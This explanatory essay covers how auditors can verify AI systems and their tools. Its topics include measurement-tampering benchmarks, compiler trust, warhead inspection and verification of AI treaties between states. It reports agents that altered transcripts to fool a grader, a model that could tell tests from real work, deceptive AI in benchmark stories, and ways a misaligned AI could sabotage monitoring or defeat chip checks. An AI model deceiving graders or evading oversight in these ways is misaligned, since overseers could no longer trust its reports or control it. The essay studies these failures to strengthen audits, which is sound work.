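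The owner could also investigate afterwards by having another AI design an experiment to reveal any tampering. But that AI could propose an experiment that secretly fakes the signs of tampering in an untouched room, so an alarming result would not prove that tampering had occurred. The owner might trust only short experiments, assuming that exposing real tampering takes less work than faking it. To show how this could fail, the center supposes that exposing T steps of tampering takes (T − 100)/10 steps. Exposing 200 steps of tampering would then take only 10 steps, but exposing 2,500 would take 240. If a simple fake takes 200 steps, any limit short enough to exclude it would also exclude the experiment that exposes the more elaborate tampering.

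Other researchers hoped to eliminate the human simulator through training. A direct translator gives different answers about a real diamond and a perfect fake, so trainers could reward reporters whose answers vary more. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* argues that a human simulator could earn this reward by choosing at random among the explanations that fit the video.

The center claims only that such failures are possible, but does not estimate how likely they are. Rejecting every method that has a conceivable counterexample makes sense for a system much more capable than its owners. It is too strict for an invoice agent, which cannot rewrite the bank's records or move stock around the warehouse. But the agent might alter a loading-bay scanner's readings if the scanner sends them over the company's network. An auditor should therefore care more about who can access each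 sensor than about how many there are, because three cameras on one network offer little more protection than one against an agent that controls the network.

Good readings can mislead even when nobody has tampered with them. A model trained to predict what the scanner will record also learns to reproduce the scanner's mistakes. Its predictions could match every reading and still be wrong about what arrived.

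### Looking for signs of tampering

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether a model's internal workings could reveal that someone had faked the measurements. One of their four sets of examples contains short programs that protect or steal a "diamond" in a simulated vault, with checks on the diamond's hardness, shine and name. Another contains stories by GPT-4 about an AI that must earn a certain profit. In each story, an auditor looks at the bank's website, phones the bank and analyses the transactions. The AI earns the money in some stories and plans to deceive the auditor in others, for instance with a forged bank website.

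The researchers trained models to predict the measurements, then tried to separate real successes from fake ones using reliable answers only for easy cases without tampering. One of the better methods started with cases where the checks disagreed. If two checks show a diamond and another does not, something is probably wrong. A detector can learn what such cases look like inside the model, then search for the same signs where all the checks agree. METR reasoned similarly when it argued that serious falsification by the Hugging Face agents would have left failed attempts behind.

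| Examples | Methods that beat simple baselines | How close they came to a detector trained on the true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond programs | Four | Close, according to the paper's summary table, but not according to its text |
| Stories about profit | Three | Not close |
| Edited texts | Two | Not close |
| Programs with test cases | None | Not close |

These results are modest, and the tests were easier than a real audit because the detectors did not face a system that was trying to evade them. People or GPT-4 had invented the tampering in advance. GPT-4 also supplied both the auditor's findings and the true answers for the stories, so this benchmark had no external anchor.

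Later work has had more success at finding knowledge that a model conceals. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. An AI auditor then tried to discover the fact. The most effective techniques supplied the opening words of the model's answer and let the model complete it. These techniques are useful when people could recognise the hidden fact once they saw it. But the researchers could tell when the auditor was right because they had planted the secrets themselves, and the vault's owner has no known answer to check against.

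### Was it really a person?

Sensors cannot measure whether an explanation was misleading or a payment was reasonable, so people have to judge. An auditor who asks a panel of reviewers needs to know that they did not paste the questions into a chatbot. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of the online workers they paid to summarise medical abstracts had used a language model.

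Proof of personhood addresses part of this problem. An issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who has not enrolled before, then gives them a digital credential. The holder can later prove they have a valid credential without revealing who they are. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, does this by scanning people's irises. It had enrolled more than ten million people by 2025, well under 1% of internet users. In 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data there, and in 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete Kenyans' biometric data.

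Certified authorship goes further by linking a person to a particular text. A device could check the writer's identity, record the typing and sign the finished document. Ortulanu considers this the most direct way to obtain data with a separate origin, but in April 2026 he still described the problems of privacy and adoption as unresolved. Certifying enough text to train a large model would also be a huge project.

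Neither kind of proof shows that the ideas came from the person. Someone with a valid credential can copy out a chatbot's answer by hand, or lend the credential to somebody else. An auditor with twenty reviewers can more simply put them in a room with paper copies and no internet connection. This would not work for millions of documents, but few audits need millions of human judgements.

### Text from before generative AI

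A text's age can show that a person wrote it, even without a credential. Physicists have long built sensitive instruments with "low-background steel", made before the first nuclear tests, because later steel picked up traces of radioactive fallout. The programmer John Graham-Cumming borrowed the name for a website that lists collections of text from before generative AI. In 2024 Robyn Speer stopped updating wordfreq, a database of how often people use different words, because AI-written text had polluted its web sources.

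Such text has a separate origin, but it is often a poor test of a model that may have seen the answers in training. It also doesn't cover recent events, such as a supplier opening for business last month. The date on a file is weak evidence of its age, since an AI can write a convincing letter dated 2015. A copy that a library or an outside witness has held since then is much better evidence. For the invoice auditor, the most useful old text may be the company's paper archive, which a model is less likely to have seen. It could show a supplier's signature and bank details from before anyone installed the agent.

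People can also add to this stock. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* proposes that an AI should set out its reasoning in records that list its claims, evidence and limits. A person would check each record, and later users could see who had approved it. This would save people from repeating the same checks, but the reliability of an approval depends on how well the reviewer can spot bad reasoning.

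### Do reviewers lose their skill?

*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, argues that people become less able to check AI's work as AI improves. Reviewers keep their skills through practice, and AI now does the work that gave them that practice. A lawyer who spends two years checking AI-drafted contracts, for example, may become worse at noticing what a contract leaves out.

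The article also cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots erred about 55% of the time when an automated system was wrong and they had the information to catch it. This is evidence of overreliance but not of lost skill, because the pilots may have had the skill and not used it. To test for lost skill, researchers have to measure how people perform without the AI.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues did this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* in 2025. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can become cancerous. Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in late 2021, then used it on some days and not on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool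 arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Period | AI in use? | Colonoscopies | Share that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

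The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and tired or hurried doctors might miss more. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. The detection rate with AI gives some support to these doubts. Randomised trials have generally found that such tools help doctors find more adenomas, but these doctors found fewer with the tool than they had earlier without it. Either their own skill had fallen by more than the tool could make up for, or something else had changed at the centres.

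Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill, and they may instead have paid less attention on days without the tool. A better study would randomly choose which doctors get the AI, then test all of them without it. But for an auditor, inattention is almost as bad as lost skill, because both weaken the human check on the AI's mistakes. Practice also cannot remove every weakness, since some cases are hard for both people and AI.

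The World Economic Forum article recommends regular work without AI, much as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. The invoice auditor could read a batch of raw log entries each month before seeing the model's summary, and a colleague could plant a few known errors in the batch. A falling score would give early warning that the auditor was getting worse at finding errors, though the exercise would take up some of the time that the model was meant to save.

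## What vouches for the auditor's own tools?

Even an auditor who reads raw log entries reads them through a program. A compiler translated that program from source code, which people can read, into machine code, which the computer runs. Another compiler built that compiler, and everything ran on chips that the auditor didn't make. If any of these is corrupt, the entries on the screen may not be the ones in the log.

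Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, argued in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) that reading a tool's source code cannot rule out tampering. A corrupt compiler can insert code that appears nowhere in a program's source, and can do the same to the next compiler it builds, even if that compiler's own source is clean. Thompson concluded that people can fully trust only code they wrote entirely themselves, and suggested that whether they trust the programmers may matter more. He also warned that corruption gets harder to detect closer to the hardware.

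Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs. According to *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a bug made the altered compiler grow by one byte each time someone rebuilt it. The group noticed the growth and eventually disabled the attack by experimenting, but Thompson isn't sure they ever understood what they had found. A cruder attack on software-building tools spread much further in 2015, when developers used a counterfeit copy of Apple's programming software that added malicious code to an estimated 4,000 or more iPhone apps.

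### Checking one compiler with another

An auditor cannot test a compiler just by comparing its output with another compiler's, because two compilers normally turn the same source into different machine code even when neither has been tampered with. Henry Spencer suggested a way around this in 1998, and Wheeler (2010) worked it out in detail in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a paper first published in 2005.

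Suppose the auditor suspects compiler A. She has A's source code and a second compiler, T.

| Step | Compiler she runs | What she compiles | What she should get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A | A's source | An exact copy of A |
| First compilation | T | A's source | B, which behaves like A but has different machine code |
| Second compilation | B | A's source | C, an exact copy of A |

B differs from A because T built it, and B may run on a different kind of processor. But if A's source accurately describes A, then A and B follow the same instructions and should produce the same file from the same input. A plays no part in making C, so a corrupt A cannot influence the result. If C matches A bit for bit, A contains nothing that its source does not show. If they differ, either A is corrupt or one of the method's assumptions is false.

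Wheeler calls T the "trusted" compiler, but T can have bugs and even malicious code of its own. The auditor needs good reason to believe that T has no hidden code that would affect this test in the same way as any hidden code in A. The same applies to the computer she uses and the program that compares the files. T must also handle the programming language the way A's source requires, and the compiler that the source describes must always produce the same output from the same input.

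This makes the method much less vulnerable to common-cause failure than a vote between programs. Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes because some cases were hard for everyone. T could produce a false match only by reproducing A's hidden code exactly, which is very unlikely to happen by accident. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers, and the auditor can choose T after the attack.

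In his 2009 dissertation, Wheeler formally proved the method and tried it on four compilers, including one he had deliberately corrupted and GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry. The developers of GNU Mes, a small C compiler, later applied it using three versions of GCC on three operating systems and got identical results. Wheeler welcomed this but thought it added only limited confidence, because the three systems shared many components and the compilers were all versions of GCC.

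After a match, the auditor also has to read the source, because it could contain a backdoor. The match is still valuable because source code is much easier to review than machine code.

### Starting from 357 bytes

Another approach, called bootstrapping, is to start with a program small enough for a person to check completely, then use it to build everything else. GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes an operating system project in which more than 22,000 software packages now descend from a single 357-byte program. At an earlier stage, according to GNU Guix's *Guix Reduces Bootstrap Seed by 50%*, the project depended on about 120 megabytes of ready-made machine code, over 300,000 times as much.

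The small program is called hex0. Its readable version lists each byte as two characters, with comments explaining what the bytes do. Removing the comments and converting each pair of characters into a byte produces the program itself, so no compiler comes between what the auditor reads and what the computer runs. The whole program takes up 714 characters, less than half a page.

According to the GNU Guix manual, hex0 builds a slightly more capable tool, hex1. A series of further tools leads to Mes and then to the ordinary C compilers that build the rest of the system. Each tool has readable source, but reading all of it takes much more work than reading hex0. Checking only the newest version would miss malicious code that someone put into one version and removed from the next after the damage was done, so Wheeler recommends repeating his test on every release, or at least periodically.

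When Wheeler announced his dissertation, the security researcher Evron (2009) objected in a mailing-list message, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, that the problem does not stop at the compiler. Evron argued that the chain continues until people take something on blind faith. Wheeler answered that "compiler" can include other components. An auditor could test all of a machine's software this way, including its operating system, by rebuilding it on another machine.

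The hardware is harder to check because nobody can compare two chips as easily as two files. Chip designers also license parts of their designs from other companies, often without being allowed to see what is inside. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a sabotaged processor. A single factory employee could have made the change, which could be as small as one logic gate, the basic component of a digital circuit. Wheeler sees some hope in an X-ray technique that may be able to map an entire chip without damaging it.

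### An old computer for checking warheads

Researchers in nuclear disarmament have faced this hardware problem for over thirty years. Inspectors can confirm that an object is a genuine warhead by comparing the radiation it gives off with a reference warhead's, but a full measurement would reveal secrets about the weapon's design. According to *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, this is partly why past treaties between Washington and Moscow concentrated on missiles and bombers instead of warheads.

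An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement but shows only "pass" or "fail". The host country fears that the device might leak the measurement to the inspectors, and the inspectors fear that the host has hidden a switch in it that turns a fail into a pass. Each side therefore has reason to distrust a device supplied by the other. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that no system had yet satisfied both sides.

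One proposal for warhead inspections is to use an Apple IIe from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one. A chip this simple has little room to hide anything, and enthusiasts have mapped its whole circuit from photographs. Its designers also had no reason to sabotage it, because nobody had yet imagined using it to inspect warheads.

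The prototype sorts about 262,000 gamma rays into twelve energy bands and compares the counts with the reference:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the count in band i for the inspected object, and Tᵢ is the count for the reference. A band with 1,100 counts instead of 1,000 adds 10 to the total. Kütt and Glaser used radioactive cobalt as a stand-in for a genuine warhead, and added a little caesium to represent a fake. In 150 measurements of each, the two sets of totals were clearly separate. A measurement should take two or three minutes in a real inspection.

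Kütt and Glaser still had to build two new circuit boards for the old machine, one to power the detector and one to turn its signals into numbers. They published the designs, but if someone tampered with the second board, the old processor would treat false readings as real ones. Factories still make the 6502, so an inspector also needs evidence that a particular chip is as old as it looks. Kütt and Glaser suggest confirming its age or history, or using X-rays to compare it with the known design.

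### When AI helps to build the tools

The old processor is reassuring because it was designed before anyone had a motive to corrupt it. Wheeler likewise recommends an old compiler, which is unlikely to contain hidden code aimed at a program written later. He adds that the auditor should use protected original copies, because someone could have altered a copy from the internet. Text from before generative AI has the same advantage, but it too should come from protected original copies.

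AI now writes much new software and helps engineers design chips, so auditors will find it harder to get new tools that AI has not influenced. For example, Claude helped build FlashProve.

How old a tool needs to be depends on whom the auditor suspects. A laptop and compiler from 2015 are older than any current language model, so the invoice agent and related models could not have influenced their design. These tools offer less protection against a government that was already tampering with chips in 2015. Old machines also have security holes that attackers have had years to study, so the auditor should keep the machines off the network.

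The oldest machines are too weak for many jobs. The 6502 can address only 64 kilobytes of memory at a time, while one of Sable's proofs that a model produced an output is 141 megabytes. But a small checker does not always need a fast computer or a trustworthy author. Even if an AI had written hex0, a person could check every byte. The same is largely true of a proof checker's kernel, though kernels are bigger and have had bugs.

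An auditor can also gain some of the benefits of an old tool by making choices late. An AI that helped design a chip in 2025 could not have aimed sabotage at the specific checking program an auditor wrote in 2026. Wheeler suggests rearranging a program's source without changing what it does, so that hidden code is less likely to recognise it. The auditor could randomise both the rearrangement and the choice of computer. These precautions work best against sabotage aimed at a particular program. They would not stop a backdoor that gives an attacker control of the whole machine, whatever program it is running.

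None of this verifies an AI model that the auditor uses as a tool. Wheeler's method is useful because a compiler has source code that people can read, but a model's weights have no readable equivalent. Reading the training data and software that produced the weights would not tell anyone how the model will behave, and GPU rounding would make it difficult to repeat the training exactly.

### Can a source of knowledge vouch for itself?

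Philosophers have a more general version of this problem. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, calls a source of belief "basic" if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability uses premises from that same source. Suppose someone reports a goldfinch outside the window. A friend could check by looking, but that relies on eyesight too. A camera doesn't help, because somebody has to look at the photographs or at whatever instrument reads them. Alston thinks it plausible that the senses, memory and reasoning are all basic, but says he has not proved that any source is.

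He argues that circular arguments of this kind can still justify a belief. If people can be justified in believing what they see without first proving that their eyesight is reliable, then a long record of correct sightings can support the conclusion that it is reliable. Requiring that proof first would lead to an endless demand for further proofs.

But the argument cannot convince someone who really doubts eyesight, because that person has no reason to accept the sightings. Nor can anyone argue separately for every premise they use. Alston compares supporting a belief to tying something down with rope. People can secure any particular belief as firmly as they like, but they cannot also tie down the rope, the rope that holds it, and so on.

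*Selected Papers in Honor of William P. Alston* (2016) describes Alston's position as surprisingly divided, because he still thought circular arguments could not provide everything people want from a justification. He later appealed to practical rationality to assess sources of belief without assuming they are reliable. Lammenranta argues in *Circularity and Stability* that this attempt fails.

The limit on persuasion matters most for audits. Suppose a developer has a model check its own past verdicts, and the model judges nearly all of them correct. The record would look just as good if the model had repeated its mistakes when checking. It may reassure a developer who already trusts the model, but it gives a regulator who doubts the model no reason to be reassured. Auditors must be able to defend their conclusions to sceptics, so they need evidence from a source other than the model.

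Auditors can often get independent evidence that an AI model is reliable, because a model is not what Alston calls a basic source, one whose reliability can't be shown without relying on the source itself. People can compare a model's forecasts with storms and its approvals with bank statements. Alston's argument, like Yampolskiy's regress of verifiers, implies that every audit eventually rests on something unproved, but that could be the auditor's own eyesight and reasoning rather than a model related to the system under audit.

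### Thermometers with nothing to check them against

People have built very accurate instruments without a verified one to start from. Hasok Chang's 2004 book traces how they did this for temperature, and *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes, summarises it. Checking a thermometer requires knowing the true temperature, which seems to require a thermometer that is already right. Different liquids also expand differently, so when a mercury thermometer reads 50 degrees, one filled with alcohol reads 44 and one filled with water reads 26.

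Early instrument makers looked for things that always have the same temperature. They tried blood, melting butter and the cellars of the Paris Observatory. Boiling water seemed better, but the scientist Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air from it, and found that the water then boiled at 112.2°C. The boiling point had looked fixed largely because ordinary water contains air and nobody had tried to remove it. The temperature of steam was steadier, but even its apparent stability depended partly on dust in the air.

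In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature. He reasoned that thermometers of the same type should at least agree with one another. According to the NYU notes, mercury thermometers made from two kinds of glass read 354 and 360.5 degrees when an air thermometer read 350. Two air thermometers containing air at different densities never differed by more than 0.3 degrees, even at about 340 degrees. Regnault therefore preferred air thermometers at high temperatures.

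His air thermometers relied on readings from mercury thermometers, the type he had discredited. Chang thinks this was legitimate, because the readings affected only a small amount of air and what mattered was whether the final results agreed. He calls the wider process epistemic iteration. People began with their sense of hot and cold, used it to develop devices that showed which of two things was warmer, and then added numerical scales. Each new standard had to agree broadly with the previous one but could correct it. For example, lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold, but an instrument shows the water is the same temperature throughout.

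Chang does not think this progress can mean getting closer to the truth, because nobody can compare a reading with the true temperature. Isaac (2019) disagrees in *Epistemic loops and measurement realism*. He points out that scientists found nearly the same value for Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, using very different methods. One method used the random movement of tiny particles in a fluid, and another used the charge of the electron. Isaac argues that such agreement shows the methods have found something real.

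Isaac's test is more useful to auditors than Regnault's, because instruments of one type can share a fault that makes them agree. Kohli's nine AI judges sometimes agreed unanimously on a wrong answer. An auditor would learn more if a bank statement, a supplier's memory and a model's reading of the logs all pointed to the same payment than if several judges of one type agreed on it.

### Water does not study the thermometer

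METR's investigation supports the idea that auditors can start with unreliable tools and improve them, since its later searches caught tampering that earlier ones had missed. Chang gives a similar example in the NYU notes when he says he can see the scratches on his glasses while wearing them.

But the history of temperature is less encouraging about systems that react to being checked, since water does not change how it boils because someone is measuring it. Opus 4.8 could often tell tests from real work, and some of the Hugging Face agents altered their transcripts to fool a grader. If a system can influence several instruments, it might make them agree on a false result. It could also look for unusual conditions in which a check fails. De Luc had to shake water for four weeks to create such conditions, while an AI could quickly try thousands of variations.

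A test can become unreliable even if the system does not recognise it. If developers keep training a model until it passes a particular test, its score may improve without a matching improvement elsewhere. Thermometer makers also had more than a century to improve their instruments and could keep testing them on the same water, whereas AI developers replace their models within months.

Auditors have one advantage that Regnault lacked. They can keep an exact copy of a model, run it thousands of times from the same starting point and change one detail at a time. If the copy's weights stay fixed and it has no access to earlier sessions, it cannot learn from one test how to behave in the next. Auditors can therefore improve their tests while the model stays the same. But they have to make sure the copies are isolated, which OpenAI's agents were not.

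## How would rival states verify each other's AI?

An auditor who tests copies of a model has to be sure that they are copies of the right model. A government that suspects a rival of building a dangerous AI system can't rely on the rival to supply the right model, or even to admit that the system exists. Researchers who study possible AI treaties therefore try to design checks that would work against a state determined to cheat.

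*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out one of the most detailed designs. It covers rules about large-scale computing, meaning thousands of specialised AI chips running for months. For example, a treaty might limit the computing used to train a model or require safety tests before a wide release.

### Four ways to cheat

Suppose a country declares that it has 10,000 AI chips and used them for three months to train one model. It could be breaking the treaty in any of four ways:

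- **A false account.** The country trained a different model from the one it described, or used different data.
- **An honest account of something forbidden.** It describes the model truthfully and hopes nobody notices that the model lacks a required approval.
- **Secret work on known chips.** The 10,000 chips also trained a second model.
- **Secret chips.** The country has another data centre that it never declared.

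Inspectors have to guard against all four, because a cheating state will choose the one they are least likely to catch. If inspectors would detect each of the first three 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 40% of the time, a careful violator faces about a 40% chance of exposure.

Baker and colleagues use "layer" for a set of similar methods that could deal with all four kinds of cheating. They describe six layers.

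| Layer | What it observes | What inspectors must trust | How it could fail | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The code and data each chip uses | The chip's designers, makers and secret keys | Someone breaks the chip's security | Versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The taps, and that no connection bypasses them | The data is encrypted or disguised | Prototypes exist, but the analysis is an unsolved problem |
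| Physical sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | The sensors, and the computers that re-run declared work | The violation is smaller than the measurement error | Needs research, manufacturing and installation |
| Whistleblowers | What staff know | That someone who knows will report it | A few loyal people do the secret work | Could start fairly soon |
| Interviews | Whether staff give consistent accounts | That staff cannot all lie convincingly | Staff rehearse their answers | Could start fairly soon |
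| National intelligence | Informants, communications and computer networks | The agencies that collect the evidence | The other state's counterintelligence | Already in use, but hard for other countries to check |

Security features inside the chips would give inspectors the clearest view of how a model was trained. A chip could sign a certificate showing which code and data produced the model, much as an enclave attests to a test score. But the state under inspection owns the chips and controls the building, so it could tamper with them. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. If inspectors found a flaw in chips already in use, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

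Taps and sensors avoid some of this difficulty because they are separate devices that engineers can design for security instead of speed and add to existing chips. A tap may have to handle between 100 gigabytes and 10 terabytes of data per second, so it would have to record a random sample or analyse the data as it passes. Nobody yet knows how to prove from such recordings that a group of chips ran only the declared program.

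Sensors can help inspectors account for how chips are used. In three months, 10,000 chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours. Inspectors could re-run random pieces of the declared work, estimate how many chip-hours all of it should have taken, and check whether that falls short of the total. If their estimate could be wrong by 5%, a secret project using 500 chips throughout the period might go unnoticed. With a million chips, the same margin of error could leave a project using 50,000 undetected.

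Inspectors also need somewhere to examine another country's secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest a small computing centre where the inspectors supply and secure the computers, while the inspected state controls the rooms around them and limits what information leaves, perhaps to a pass or fail result. The information barriers proposed for warhead inspections have a similar purpose, but in this design neither side has to rely on one device for both accuracy and secrecy.

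The last three layers depend on how hard it is for a large group to keep a secret. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors meet regularly and privately with such people, and might offer rewards for reporting violations. They say better lie detectors could make the interviews more reliable, but recommend against developing them because governments could abuse them.

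### Do six layers give six independent chances?

Baker and colleagues want each layer to be able to cover all four kinds of cheating by itself, so that the others still do if one fails. They describe the layers as largely independent and argue that the layers also protect one another. For instance, a state that wanted to sabotage its chips would need engineers to do it, and any of them might reveal the sabotage.

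This is an advantage, but some of the layers could fail together. A small, loyal and closely watched team could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews, and would leave less for intelligence agencies to find. Taps and sensors are likely to share the computing centre that analyses their results. Suppose each layer misses 30% of violations. If the misses are independent, only 0.07% of violations get past all six. If the three personnel layers always fail together, and so do the two that use external devices, the figure is 2.7%, which is 37 times as high but still far below the 30% missed by a single layer.

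Some layers also interfere with each other. Encryption that protects data inside and between chips can prevent a network tap from reading that data unless the inspected state shares its keys, and better computer security makes it harder for foreign intelligence agencies to look inside.

The chip layer is not quite complete on its own either. It deals with hidden data centres by using chips that block forbidden work, but this doesn't cover older chips without that feature. Inspectors would have to find those by other means, such as satellites and informants.

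### Finding the chips

Hidden data centres are probably the weakest point in verification between states. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight treaty proposals and finds that most of their detail concerns monitoring facilities that inspectors already know about. It argues that detecting hidden ones is the first task to become impossible as better AI methods reduce the number of chips a violation needs.

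Epoch AI, a research group, has located data centres holding about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, but ownership does not show where the chips are. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments could do better. Satellites can reliably identify a data centre that uses more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

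A state could stay below that size by dividing the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 100,000 H100s split between 20 sites, each using about 6 megawatts, comparable to 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart think a state could afford this even if training across several sites cost 30% more.

They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. This is practical for new chips because only a few companies can make advanced ones. The millions of chips already in use are harder to track because inspectors would first have to find them.

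One way to track a chip's location is to send it a message and time the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of it. Delays can only make a chip seem further away than it is. This is a good external anchor, since no AI system can change the speed of light. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could have a different machine near Singapore answer in its place.

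*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends this method together with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It found that the cost would be significant but manageable, and warned that the method's weaknesses had received too little attention.

In the United States, the proposed Chip Security Act would require companies to track exported chips. The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia representatives privately told Congressman Bill Foster the company could meet them. On November 30, Nvidia announced that some cloud companies abroad would have to use its tracking tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and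 tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. Lawmakers still hope to attach such proposals to the annual defence bill, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

These measures are export controls, which one country imposes on others. They could help build the technology for a treaty, but China has little reason to trust a tracking system that an American company operates. Under the bill, the system would show only where chips are, and Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes that it could not switch off a smuggled chip.

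### What people have built

Some of the other equipment exists in early form. Scher and Thiergart proposed limiting the speed of the connections between groups of chips. In ordinary training, copies of a model have to exchange enormous amounts of data. Copies that only answer users' questions can work separately, so a speed limit could prevent large training runs while still allowing a company to serve its customers.

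Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested this on four chips in two machines.

| Activity | Data passing between the machines |
|---|---|
| Answering questions in text | About 10 kilobytes per second on average |
| Generating images | Up to about 700 kilobytes per second |
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second |
| Training designed to communicate less | Nothing most of the time, with bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second |

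A limit of one megabyte per second separated the permitted work from the training. In the last case, each machine trained alone for 500 steps before sharing its results. This cut total traffic by about 99%, but the bursts of traffic still revealed the training.

The result is encouraging for ordinary training, but the test was tiny. All the monitoring software also ran on machines that the inspected party would control, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable". They left open whether the limit would stop reinforcement learning, in which a model spends most of its time producing answers and little of it updating its weights. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve leading models, so this gap could be large.

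Two groups, Ulyssean and Amodo, have built prototype network taps. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting taps on every wire between a data centre's AI chips and the outside world. The taps would record a hash of everything that passes, and an auditor could later demand the original data and check it against the hash. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) describes a related system that engineers could add to existing data centres. The two states wouldn't have to agree to trust any digital component, because they would repeat calculations, compare results and physically monitor the equipment.

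Opinions differ on how soon this could work. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report, judges that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty most needs, such as meters inside chips and proof of how a developer trained a model, are still in research and development.

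Scher and Thiergart argue that giving inspectors access can make up for missing technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras with existing technology. If chips were not secure enough to provide reliable evidence about a training run, inspectors could read the code themselves. The obstacle would then be political, because a government would have to accept foreign inspectors near some of its most valuable secrets.

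Governments have not yet gone nearly that far. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that these arrangements include no verification, and VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported in mid-November that the two countries' mechanism for warning each other was not yet operating. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) concludes that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing.

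### Would advanced AI defeat the checks?

Scher and Thiergart warn that a system designed against today's spies may fail once AI systems match human experts. The most serious attack considered in one influential security study was roughly equivalent to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. A future attack might use 100,000 expert-level AI systems to look for flaws in chips that take years to replace, break the cryptography that protects records, or invent ways to make chips outside the factories that inspectors watch.

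Automation would also leave fewer people who could expose a secret project. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to report violations. A government could have that training removed, but whoever removed it could also expose the project.

AI's pace of change would also make verification harder, because inspectors would have to keep revising their methods. Uppsala University (2026) notes that the inspection rules in the Chemical Weapons Convention have largely held since 1997, while AI's abilities change every 6 to 24 months.

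AI could also improve inspections. An AI auditor could examine a rival's secret code, report only whether the code broke the rules, and then have its memory wiped, which is impossible with a human inspector. But Scher and Thiergart point out that a misaligned AI (one with goals its makers did not intend) might sabotage the system it was supposed to protect.

How serious this is depends on the AI's job. If an AI writes a proof that a monitoring device's software is secure, a small program can check the proof, and the AI's goals matter much less. Baker and colleagues think such software could be small enough to prove secure, with some essential parts taking tens of thousands of lines of code rather than the millions in Linux. Progress in machine-checked proofs during 2026 makes the idea more realistic than it was when they proposed it.

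If the AI instead decides whether a mass of records shows a violation, at least one state has to trust its judgement. Rival states could each use their own model, which would give them more separation from the audited system than METR had. But Kohli's results suggest the two models would still make many of the same mistakes.

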